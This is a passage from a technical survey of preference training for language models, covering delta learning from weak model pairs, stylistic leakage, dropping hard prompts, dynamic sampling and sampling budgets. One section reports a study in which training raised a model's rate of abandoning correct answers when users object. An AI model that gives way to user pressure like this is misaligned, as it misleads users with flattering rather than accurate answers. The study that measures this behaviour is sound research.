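The result also shows how this training can go too far. The trained model turned almost every word into a heading and produced 81 of them, more than anyone would want. The pairs trained the model to add headings without indicating how many were enough, and DPO's loss does not set a limit either. This matters less for correctness, since an answer cannot be too correct, but most of the qualities that make one flawed response better than another, such as more detail, caution or explanation, can become excessive.

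Geng and colleagues then tried ordinary training data. They started from the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had published their preference data. The developers had collected responses from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o judge them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced the responses. Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters wrote every chosen response, and the version with 1.5 billion wrote every rejected one. This required no judge, because the larger model's response always counted as better.

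The starting model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training on the original Tülu 3 data raised this to 63.0, and training on the pairs from weak models raised it to 63.4, although the model that wrote the chosen responses scored only 57.5. Pairs from still weaker models, with chosen responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a half-billion-parameter model, raised the average to 59.3, even though the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 11.4 points below the model being trained.

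To find out what makes a pair useful, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. A larger average gap between the two responses' ratings produced a better trained model, but the benefit levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 points. The quality of the chosen response also mattered, but less and less once it matched the level of the policy. Other researchers have found that the chosen response's quality matters more than the gap.

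Two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and the 32-billion or 14-billion model wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected responses both lost probability during training, the displacement that Razin and colleagues described. Geng and colleagues suspect that training suppressed good responses, since even the rejected ones were much better than what the policy could write. That explanation would not apply when both responses are bad, but the probability they lose would not necessarily go to better responses.

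### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of model. Each question is a list of $d$ random numbers, and each answer is yes or no. A model is a direction in $d$-dimensional space, and it answers yes when the question is within 90 degrees of that direction. One direction, $\theta^*$, gives all the right answers. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and $\theta^*$. The cosine of that angle is $\alpha$, and a higher $\alpha$ means a more accurate model.

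A student whose direction has cosine $\alpha_0$ with $\theta^*$ learns to prefer the answers of a better teacher, with cosine $\alpha_c$, to those of a worse one, with cosine $\alpha_r$. On average, each step moves the student along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. The component of this difference along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however poor both teachers are.

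The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors, and these could do damage. Write $e$ for the part of a model's direction that does not point along $\theta^*$. The student starts to improve if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle.$$

The left side is the useful signal, and the right side is large only if the teachers' errors align with the student's. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so unrelated errors rarely align.

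Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. The cosines are about 0.81 for the student and 0.59 and 0.31 for the teachers, so the left side is 0.096. With 2,000 dimensions, the right side is typically about 0.013 in size and equally likely to help or hurt. Geng and colleagues' theorem guarantees that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student, even though the student is more accurate than both.

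The proof also shows why training has to stop in time. The student improves at first, but if it keeps moving along the same line, it ends up pointing in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$, which contains errors.

### Two models or one policy

This evidence is limited because Geng and colleagues' pairs come from two different models, one of which is reliably better on average. The two responses in a both-bad pair usually come from the same policy, so the average gap between the first and the second is zero before anyone ranks them, and only the ranking gives training a direction. Two failures may also differ very little, in which case the ranking is close to random.

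Yao and colleagues' figures show that ranking two wrong answers is much harder. GPT-4o agreed with the rule that the larger Qwen model's response is better in 80.5% of pairs, but when it compared two wrong answers, it agreed with the measure of wrongness in 56.2% of pairs.

The logistic regression proof doesn't cover this case either. It relies on the teachers' errors being unrelated to the student's, but when a policy writes its own training data, the errors in that data are its own. If the student replaces the better teacher, the 60% teacher remains the worse one, and the two make unrelated errors, the proof's condition fails. Pushing the student towards its own direction changes only its confidence, and pushing it away from a teacher that is right 60% of the time moves it away from the truth.

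Geng and colleagues tried something similar with language models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the preference reversed, it fell to 63.2. The two models probably share many errors, so moving the larger model away from the smaller one's errors would also reduce its own. But the 0.4-point gain is much smaller than the 6.2-point gain from the Qwen pairs.

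The "weak" responses may also not have been very bad. GPT-4o gave the 3-billion-parameter model's responses an average of 3.98 out of 5, against 4.44 for the chosen responses in the Tülu 3 data, so most of them were presumably acceptable. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference could reject both responses only if they had rated each 1 or 2 out of 5, and they would probably have rejected few of these pairs. Geng and colleagues show that a policy can learn from a chosen response that is worse than its usual work, but not whether it can learn from one that is a failure. Yao and colleagues address that question in a much smaller experiment.

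### How Olmo 3 widens the gap

Developers have already used this idea to train a large open model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes preference data based on Geng and colleagues' method. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen responses and the 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses.

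A development version with 7 billion parameters averaged 70.3 on a set of ten benchmarks before this stage. Further fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9, so the chosen responses helped only when paired with the rejected ones. The developers had already fine-tuned the model on a lot of similar data, and they suspect that the chosen responses were no longer good enough to be worth imitating.

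The model also improved on AIME, a difficult high school maths competition, where its chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts rose. This figure would have changed little if DPO had only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. So training on the contrast seems to have helped the model solve some new problems, as defenders of both-bad pairs would hope.

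For the version that answers without long reasoning, the developers also wanted a second kind of pair, in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from many models. They first updated an older recipe with newer and better models, but the resulting data was no better than the old data and sometimes worse. Their explanation is that nearly all the new models were good, so the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. They therefore made the rejected responses worse on purpose, by always including weak models in the set and taking the lowest-rated response as the rejected one. With these changes, the new pairs clearly beat the old data. Combining them with the pairs from the two Qwen models worked better than using either kind alone.

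This widens the gap by making the rejected response worse, and leaves the chosen response as good as before. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 83.2 on the same ten benchmarks, well above the model in training, so most of these pairs do not consist of two bad responses. *Olmo 3* supports the claim that a clear contrast matters, but it doesn't test whether the contrast is enough when the chosen response is bad.

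A developer with a single policy could still adapt the method by pairing the best and worst of several samples. If the quality of the policy's samples on a prompt follows a bell curve, the best and worst of ten differ on average by 2.7 times as much as two random ones. When all ten are failures, both responses in the pair are still bad, but a judge is more likely to rank them correctly. Yao and colleagues did something similar by keeping only the pairs with the largest score gaps.

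### Learning which model wrote the response

The most serious objection to Geng and colleagues' recipe is that a policy can fit the pairs without learning anything about quality. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one. DPO trains the policy to predict which response in a pair is the chosen one, and the best way to do this is to work out which model wrote it. The implicit score that fits the labels best is

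$$\log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)},$$

the log of how much more likely $C$ is than $R$ to write the response. Quality affects this ratio only because the better model writes good responses more often. Every other consistent difference between the two models affects it in the same way.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a single stylistic habit gives away. Say that $C$ shows the habit in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and $R$ in a fraction $p_r$. Someone who looks at nothing else, and guesses when the two responses are alike, will pick out the chosen response with accuracy

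$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert.$$

For example, suppose the larger model uses bold type in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. In 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, only the chosen response has bold type, and in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, only the rejected one does. In the other 38%, both or neither have it, and guessing gets half of them right. The total accuracy is 56% + 19% = 75%, as the formula gives. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the larger model still uses bold type more often.

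Real differences can be larger than this. In Curci and colleagues' data, the larger model's response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B and in 87% of pairs from two sizes of Gemma 2. They also trained a simple classifier on formatting features of GSM8K solutions, such as bold type and the marks around the final answer, but not length. For one pair of models, it distinguished chosen from rejected responses perfectly.

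Curci and colleagues then compared training results, starting with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a preference dataset that its developers had made for it using responses from many models and an AI judge. Training on that dataset raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. They then kept the prompts but had a pair of models rewrite the responses, and repeated this with five different pairs. The average change with the rewritten data was −0.14 points. During training, the policies learned to order about 27 percentage points more of the rewritten response pairs correctly than of the original ones, but their benchmark scores did not improve. This is what one would expect if the policies had learned to recognise which model wrote each response.

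Defenders of the recipe can answer some of this. Geng and colleagues ran nearly the same comparison on a larger model from the same family, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and got the opposite result. Training on pairs from two small Qwen models raised the model's average from 50.0 to 55.0, and training on the developers' own data raised it to 54.8.

The choice of models may account for part of the disagreement. In three of Curci and colleagues' five pairs, the model that wrote the rejected responses was better than the one in training, at least at maths. One of these was the finished 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which solves 67.5% of GSM8K problems, while the version in training solved 51.9%. Geng and colleagues had already seen harm when both responses were much better than the policy's own. The three pairs with a stronger rejected model lowered the average by 0.4 to 0.9 points, while the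 two with Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected model raised it by 0.5 and 0.7. Even 0.7 is far below 4.80, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

Curci and colleagues also did not show directly that style was the cause. They could not remove every stylistic habit from a large and varied dataset, so they tested the idea indirectly by drawing the responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge. This should make any one habit a less reliable clue. The change helped three of the four policies. For Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points, compared with 3.83 for the original judged data. Variety among the models therefore seems to matter, but much of the gap to the judged data remains, and the judge may be responsible for it.

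### Traits that appear in no single pair

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* describes an unwanted trait that, unlike length and bold type, was not visible in the data. The trait is giving up a correct answer because the user objects. The paper measured it with 1,000 factual questions that every model under study answered correctly, following each answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagrees.

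The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model without long reasoning gave way 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Most of the increase came from the pairs written by the two Qwen3 models. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the labels were reversed, so that the small model's responses were chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%.

Hardly anything in the pairs resembles this behaviour. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples in the dataset involve a user correcting a fact, and in none of them does the model abandon a right answer. Chosen responses agreed with the user's stated view no more often than rejected ones did. But Qwen3-32B gives way under pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and some trace of this difference is evidently present in all of its responses. Across 15 more policies trained on pairs from different models, the log of the ratio between the two models' rates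 explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained policy gave way. The same thing happened with six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not lower the rate.

The evidence is hard to dismiss because reversing the labels reversed the effect, though it comes from students of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of test. In a way, it is also the best demonstration that Geng and colleagues are right about direction. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase, so the policy must have learned mainly from the difference between the two models. But it learned from the whole difference, including parts that nobody had chosen.

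Defenders reply that a developer can pick two models that are about equally prone to giving way, or let a judge choose from a large pool of models. The judged half of the Olmo 3 data caused less than half of the increase. Tülu 3's preference data all came from a judge and a pool of models, and the rate went down slightly during DPO. Replacing those responses with ones from the two Qwen3 models more than doubled the rate.

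Pairs sampled from a single policy don't start with this problem. Before they are ranked, both responses are equally likely to show a given stylistic habit, so $p_c = p_r$ in Curci and colleagues' formula. But ranking can bring the problem back. AI judges, for instance, tend to prefer longer answers. If one of two bad responses is clearly closer to a good answer, that preference may not matter much. If they are about equally bad, length may decide which one the judge chooses, in which case the policy will learn to write longer bad responses.

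## The view that prompts the policy cannot yet handle should be dropped

The simplest way to keep a policy from learning to write longer bad responses is to leave out the prompts that produce them. A developer samples from the policy, finds the prompts it nearly always fails, and trains on the rest. Some pipelines, including Pang and colleagues' general procedure, already do this.

Hard prompts are expensive, for one thing. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of samples a prompt needs before it has produced at least one success and one failure. If the first sample succeeds, which happens with probability $p$, the first failure takes another $1/(1-p)$ samples on average. If the first sample fails, the first success takes another $1/p$. So

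$$\mathbb{E}[N] = p\Big(1+\frac{1}{1-p}\Big) + (1-p)\Big(1+\frac{1}{p}\Big) = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1.$$

Getting both a right and a wrong answer takes an average of 3 samples at a success rate of 50%, about 10 at 10%, and about 100 at 1%. If people judge the responses, they have to read about 100 at the lowest rate to get one useful pair. A developer who draws only two samples and makes judges choose between them pays less but gets a noisier label, because judges are poor at ranking two wrong answers, as Yao and colleagues found. If the developer spends the same money on prompts that the policy solves half the time, about half the pairs will contain one right and one wrong answer.

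Hard prompts may also make the trained policy worse, even if the samples cost nothing.

### The hardest quarter of a chat dataset

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, tested this on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 varied prompts. They sampled ten responses to each prompt from the policy, scored them with a reward model, and treated prompts with lower mean scores as harder. For training, they sampled five responses per prompt and ran DPO with the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

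They then compared the hardest quarter of the prompts with an equal number drawn at random from the other three quarters. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers:

| Policy | Before training | Hardest quarter | As many easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

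The figures for easier prompts are averages over three random draws. For Tülu the draws ranged from 28.2% to 30.8%, so luck in the choice of prompts doesn't explain the gap. But training on the hardest quarter alone still improved every policy by at least 6 points on this benchmark, though it helped less than training on easier prompts.

Response length may account for some of the difference. Tülu's responses averaged 1,502 characters after training on the hard prompts and 2,112 after training on the easier ones. The adjusted win rate should correct for most of this. The unadjusted win rates are much further apart, at 18.8% and 32.1%.

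Xiao and colleagues attribute Llama's tiny gap to its greater capability, and conclude that a strong enough model can handle hard prompts. Tülu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the same 8-billion-parameter base model, so size can't explain the difference. They differ in their later training, which for Meta's model had already included preference training. One model is weak evidence for a trend, but the result fits the idea that difficulty depends on the policy as well as the prompt.

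A developer who already has all the prompts will find it more useful to compare training on everything with leaving the hardest out. Tülu's win rate was 34.4% when trained on the full set, 36.9% without the hardest 30%, and 33.5% without a random 30%. In another version of the paper, training on only the easiest 30% gave 38.9%. For Mistral, dropping the hardest half raised the win rate from 29.2% to 31.0%.

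Some of this gain may come from tuning. Xiao and colleagues suggest using AlpacaEval 2 scores to choose how many prompts to drop, and they report the gains on the same benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a separate set of chat requests, dropping the hardest prompts added only 0.6 points for Tülu and 0.5 for Mistral. The right amount to drop is also unclear. In one version of the paper, Tülu's performance peaks when 30% of the prompts are dropped and declines after that, which is hard to reconcile with the success of dropping 70%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two other reward models, dropping 30% and dropping 70% gave almost the same results (39.0% and 39.5% with one, 39.9% and 40.1% with the other). Both beat using every prompt by about 2 to 3 points.

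### What a low mean reward measures

A prompt can have a low mean reward without being beyond the policy's ability. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores on the same prompt, so training on them does not force a reward model to put different prompts on a common scale. The reward model might give low scores to every answer to a yes-or-no question, including the correct ones, and the question would then count as hard.

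Xiao and colleagues found that two reward models with different training data and losses ranked the prompts similarly, with a correlation of 0.72. The rankings for Tülu and Llama also agreed fairly well (0.68), and more than 9,000 of the roughly 15,000 prompts in the hardest quarter were the same for both. The measure is therefore stable, but two reward models could still both score short answers too low.

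The mean also doesn't show how much the responses vary. Suppose five of the policy's ten responses to one prompt score 10 and the other five score −10, while all ten responses to another prompt score 0. Both prompts have a mean of 0, but the first yields excellent preference pairs and the second yields none. Counting the responses that score above a threshold would distinguish the two prompts. The hardest quarter of UltraFeedback probably contains some prompts of each type, so these results don't isolate the effect of both-bad pairs.

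### Three remedies that failed

Xiao and colleagues also tried to make the hard prompts useful instead of dropping them. They trained Tülu on the prompts from easiest to hardest. They raised the number of samples for the hardest prompts from 5 to 20 and used the best of the 20 as the chosen response. Finally, they took the chosen responses for the hardest prompts from Llama 3 70B Instruct, a much stronger model.

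| Training data | Adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, random order | 34.4% | 36.5% | 2,101 |
| All prompts, easy to hard | 33.8% | 34.8% | 2,093 |
| Best of 20 as chosen, hardest 20% | 33.6% | 36.1% | 2,129 |
| Best of 20 as chosen, hardest 40% | 33.2% | 34.5% | 2,071 |
| Chosen from the 70B model, hardest 20% | 34.4% | 38.1% | 2,238 |
| Chosen from the 70B model, hardest 40% | 26.1% | 33.0% | 2,659 |

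None of these clearly beat ordinary training on all the prompts, and Xiao and colleagues infer that the problem is the policy's limited capacity rather than poor chosen responses.

That doesn't follow from the table. If the policy's success rate on a prompt is 1%, 20 samples contain a good response only 18% of the time, so the best of 20 will usually be another failure. The last row looks more like a side effect of mixing models. The 70B model wrote the chosen responses and Tülu wrote the rejected ones, so the policy can reduce the loss by learning which model wrote each response, as in Curci and colleagues' experiments. The jump in length suggests it learned some of the larger model's habits. A lack of capacity would explain why good responses fail to help, but not why they would lower the score by 8 points.

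### Pairs that models learn late

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured the difficulty of each preference pair instead of each prompt. They split a preference dataset in half at random, trained one model with DPO on each half, and did this three times, which produced six models. For every pair there were then three models that had not trained on it. The pair's difficulty is the average of their losses,

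$$\text{VL}(x,y_w,y_l) = \text{average of } -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \hat\rho(y_w) - \log \hat\rho(y_l)]\big),$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the same ratio as in the DPO loss, computed with a model that has not seen the pair. The loss is high when a model that has learned from similar pairs still ranks this one wrongly. In 40 runs with four different models and varying training data, the models learned to rank 300 test pairs in much the same order, so difficulty in this sense is fairly stable.

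Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, keeps the half of the pairs with the lowest loss and trains on them from easy to hard. On UltraFeedback it raised Mistral 7B's adjusted win rate to 27.1%, against 15.1% for ordinary DPO, and Llama 3 8B's to 24.9%, against 18.2%. Training on the same pairs in random order worked about as well. The scores for ordinary DPO came from another paper, but in Gao and colleagues' own runs, four models also did better without the difficult pairs. For Qwen 2.5, keeping 64% of the data worked best for the 3-billion-parameter model, and keeping 81% worked best for the 14-billion-parameter model.

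These gains are much larger than those from dropping hard prompts, but they concern a different problem. Other models wrote the responses, so a pair can be difficult even if its chosen response is excellent. In one pair near the point where performance began to fall, the prompt is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response is right and the rejected one is wrong, but a 7-billion-parameter model can't rank them because it can't do the sum. In some of the very hardest pairs, the chosen response is a childish ramble and the rejected one is a plain, correct answer. Bad labels are apparently not the main problem, however, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. The experiments support fitting the data to the policy's ability, but they don't show what happens when both responses are bad.

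### What chat win rates leave out

Both papers rely mainly on AlpacaEval, which consists of 805 general requests. A policy could do better on those after training on easy prompts while learning nothing about the hard ones, or while getting worse at them. Gao and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K:

| Model | Before preference training | Ordinary DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.7% | 30.4% | 14.5% |
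| Llama 3 8B | 50.6% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.9% | 44.4% | 43.7% |

Selective DPO did worse on maths than ordinary DPO with all four models. Compared with ordinary DPO, Mistral gained 12 points on AlpacaEval but lost 16 on maths. Gao and colleagues give two reasons. Many of the difficult pairs involved maths, so the filter removed them. The trained model also often reached the right answer but gave it in a conversational style that the test doesn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought Mistral's maths score back to 28.6%.

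A loss of format is less worrying than a loss of ability, and for three of the models the score fell by at most 6 points. Still, a developer who removes difficult data should test the policy on difficult tasks, because a chat benchmark might show only the improvement.

### Dynamic sampling

Dropping prompts is less risky in reinforcement learning with a verifier, because in GRPO the rewards from a group of responses that are all wrong already contribute nothing to the update. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a procedure called dynamic sampling. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, the trainer discards every group that is entirely right or entirely wrong, and sampling continues with further prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. Without this, fewer groups contribute to each update as training goes on, and the updates get noisier.

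In a run that started from Qwen2.5-32B, dynamic sampling raised the score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50. This was the largest of the recipe's five improvements, but it was also added last, and the order may have affected its size.

The extra samples can take a lot of compute. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating up to 3 to 9 times as many for each batch. *DAPO* argues that more samples need not slow training much, because the longest responses take up most of the generation time. But *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that discarding a group after sampling saves only the compute for training on it. The GRESO method also avoids the sampling, by using a prompt's past rewards to predict whether its next group will be all correct or all wrong. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), this made sampling 2.4 times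 faster without reducing quality.

Not every experiment shows a benefit. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. The paper's explanation is that the filter may remove correct responses and leave only inferior ones to compare. This seems mistaken, because dynamic sampling discards whole groups, not single responses.

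Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, make a more careful criticism. They prove that for groups of size $G$, filtering multiplies the average advantage of right and wrong answers by

$$\alpha^+ = \frac{1}{1-p^{\,G-1}} \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha^- = \frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}$$

respectively. With groups of eight and a success rate of 10%, $\alpha^+$ is 1.00 and $\alpha^-$ is 1.92. The average penalty for a wrong answer nearly doubles and the average reward for a right one stays the same. Gan and colleagues conclude that on hard prompts the policy learns to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled and makes too little use of the rare right ones.

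The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The advantages in any group add up to zero, so in every mixed group the total push towards right answers equals the total push away from wrong ones (leaving aside differences in length). Filtering doesn't change this. The average penalty rises only because the filter removes all-wrong groups, whose zero advantages pulled the average down. In the example, filtering reduces the number of wrong answers per right answer from 9 to 4.7, a factor of 1.92, which exactly cancels the increase in the average penalty.

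Their remedy, which doubles the advantage of correct answers whenever fewer than half of the group is correct, works anyway. Compared with the original recipe, it raised the average over seven maths benchmarks from 34.6% to 39.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 41.5% to 46.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Multiplying by 1.5 or 2.5 also helped, but less. So it seems that a rare success on a hard prompt should get more weight than GRPO gives it. The change doesn't help with prompts that have no successes, because the trainer still discards their groups.

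### Hard or hopeless

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) seems to contradict the case for dropping prompts the policy cannot yet handle. They estimated the success rate on each GSM8K problem from five samples, then trained with GRPO on only a tenth of the problems. Qwen3-4B gained 34.2 percentage points when trained on the hardest tenth and 3.5 when trained on the easiest.

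The reason is that the hardest problems kept producing mixed groups, averaging 34% of the time over training. The easiest did so only 4% of the time, because the model soon solved them on every attempt. For Llama 3.1 8B, which started out weaker, even the easiest problems produced mixed groups 21% of the time, and the advantage of the hardest tenth shrank to 4 points.

"Hardest" here therefore included many problems that the model could sometimes solve, and GRPO ignored the groups in which the model failed every time. In Xiao and colleagues' pipeline, every prompt contributed a pair whether or not any of the five responses was good. The two results are compatible if hard prompts help when they yield an occasional success and add little when they don't. In that case, "drop the hardest 30%" would be a crude rule. A better rule would drop only the prompts on which the policy has almost no chance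 of success, which requires estimating its success rate.

### How many failures are enough

The natural estimate of $p$ is the share of successes among $k$ samples, with a verifier or a threshold on the reward deciding what counts as a success. When $k$ is small, zero successes mean less than one might think. A prompt with success rate $p$ produces $k$ failures in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

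$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k} \quad \text{for large } k.$$

| Samples, all failures | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of about 26%, at which 38% of random pairs would contain one good and one bad response. A filter that drops every prompt with no success in ten attempts would lose about a third of the prompts with a 10% success rate, since such a prompt fails all ten times in 35% of cases. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* makes the same point about groups whose answers are all wrong. The prompt may still be important, and the developer knows only that this sample contained no contrast.

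One way around this is to sample in stages. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), each prompt gets a few pilot samples, and only prompts whose pilot success rate falls within a certain range get the rest of the budget. The range deliberately favors hard prompts over nearly solved ones. Success rates of 10% and 90% give the same reward variance, but the policy is likely to get better at the hard prompt and so produce more mixed groups, while the nearly solved prompt will produce fewer.

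A developer building DPO pairs could use a similar rule. They would sample ten responses to each prompt and, if there is at least one success and one failure, make a pair from them. If all ten fail, they would sample 20 more, and set the prompt aside if all 30 fail. This rule would set aside 4% of prompts with a success rate of 10%, but 74% of those with a success rate of 1%.

*Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's success rate, updates it with every new result, and assigns samples according to how informative the prompt is likely to be, instead of applying a cut-off. For example, if every success rate is equally plausible at the start, ten straight failures lower the expected rate to 1 in 12. The prompt then gets fewer samples but isn't dropped.

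### Testing dropped prompts again

The policy can't learn from a prompt that a developer permanently removes, and the hard prompts are often the ones people most want it to handle. Records of past failures also go out of date. In *Train at the Moving Edge*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that many prompts went from useful to useless, or the reverse, between steps 500 and 1,000 of a training run. They also found that prompts chosen from old records gave weaker updates than prompts checked against the current policy.

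Their method, HIVE, therefore makes a repeatedly failed prompt less likely to be chosen without ruling it out. Part of its selection score is

$$s = \max\big(q^{\,z},\ 0.01\big),$$

where $z$ is the number of visits in a row on which all the answers got the same reward, and $q$ is a probability that the method adjusts during training. If $q$ is 0.5, the score is 50% after one such visit and 12.5% after three, and it never falls below 1%. A second check, on how uncertain the current policy is about the text of the prompt, removes candidates whose records are probably out of date. This takes less than a second per step because it requires no new responses.

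Wu and colleagues compared HIVE with dynamic sampling and with a "Pre-filter" baseline, which apparently selects prompts once, before training. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 34.4% across six maths tests with HIVE, 34.1% with dynamic sampling and 24.5% with the pre-filter. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 59.7%, 57.8% and 51.6%. HIVE also needed less than half as many samples as dynamic sampling for both models. The pre-filter did worse than dynamic sampling for all five models compared, which is a good reason to select prompts more than once.

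Iterative DPO makes it convenient to re-test prompts that were set aside, since the policy already writes new responses in every round. If the success rate on a prompt has risen from almost nothing to 10%, there is a 65% chance that ten new samples will include a success, and an 88% chance after two rounds of ten. A developer with 10,000 prompts set aside could test a random tenth of them each round by sampling ten responses to each, which would take 10,000 samples per round.

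Re-testing helps only if training on easier prompts also improves the policy on harder ones, and this happens only to a limited extent. In the run that *Don't Waste Mistakes* describes, the policy probably still could not solve most of the hard questions at the end. *XRPO* (2025) gives extra samples to prompts that the policy has rarely tried, but reports that hard prompts often remain at zero reward. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling gives every prompt the same number of samples, so it is almost certain to discard the hardest ones each time they come up, and the policy trains mostly on problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead gives the hard prompts more samples.

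## The view that more sampling will find one good response

Sampling more responses to hard prompts makes sense if the policy can already write a good response but rarely does. At a success rate of 1%, two samples will almost always both be bad and thirty will usually all be bad, but three hundred will very probably include a good response. The developer can then pair it with one of the failures, so that the chosen response is good rather than just less bad.

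The response also comes from the policy itself, so learning it may not require a large change. If a solution takes five steps and the policy gets each one right 40% of the time, it solves the problem in 0.4⁵ ≈ 1% of attempts, even though no step in a successful solution is unusual for it. Raising the accuracy of each step to 50% would triple the success rate to 3%. Since the policy wrote both responses, it also can't fit the pair by learning to recognize which model wrote each one, as it could in Curci and colleagues' experiments.

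*Reinforce-Ada* offers some evidence for this view on prompts that the starting model solved only once or twice in 16 attempts. Giving hard prompts more samples beat ordinary GRPO by a wider margin on these prompts than on the full training set, and the gap grew late in training. But the starting model's success rate on them was roughly 10%, still far from zero.

### How many samples it takes

Since all $n$ samples fail with probability $(1-p)^n$,

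$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

To have a 95% chance of getting at least one good response, a developer needs 29 samples at a success rate of 10%, 299 at 1%, and 2,995 at 0.1%. For a 90% chance at a success rate of 1%, *Knapsack RL* (2025) puts the number at 229, still far more than training runs normally use. In the run it describes, about 20% of prompts still produced only wrong answers late in training.

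Here too, an average success rate doesn't show how hard the hardest prompts are. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If the problems were all equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts each. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With many more attempts, it solves 98%, including most of those 44.

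Sampling in stages can screen out hopeless prompts and also avoids using hundreds of samples on easy ones. In one schedule from *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model tries each problem twice, then makes 10 more attempts at the unsolved ones and another 100 at those still unsolved. A problem with a 50% success rate per attempt uses fewer than 5 samples on average. One with a 1% success rate uses about 100 and has a 68% chance of being solved.

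*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) does something similar during reinforcement learning. It samples in stages until a prompt has a correct response or reaches a limit. If every attempt fails, it replaces one of the failures with a correct response saved from an earlier training step, if one is available. *DART-Math* (2024) shows why some limit is necessary. It tried to collect a set number of correct solutions for every problem, but some problems never reached the target even after extensive sampling.

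### Choosing a response and training on it

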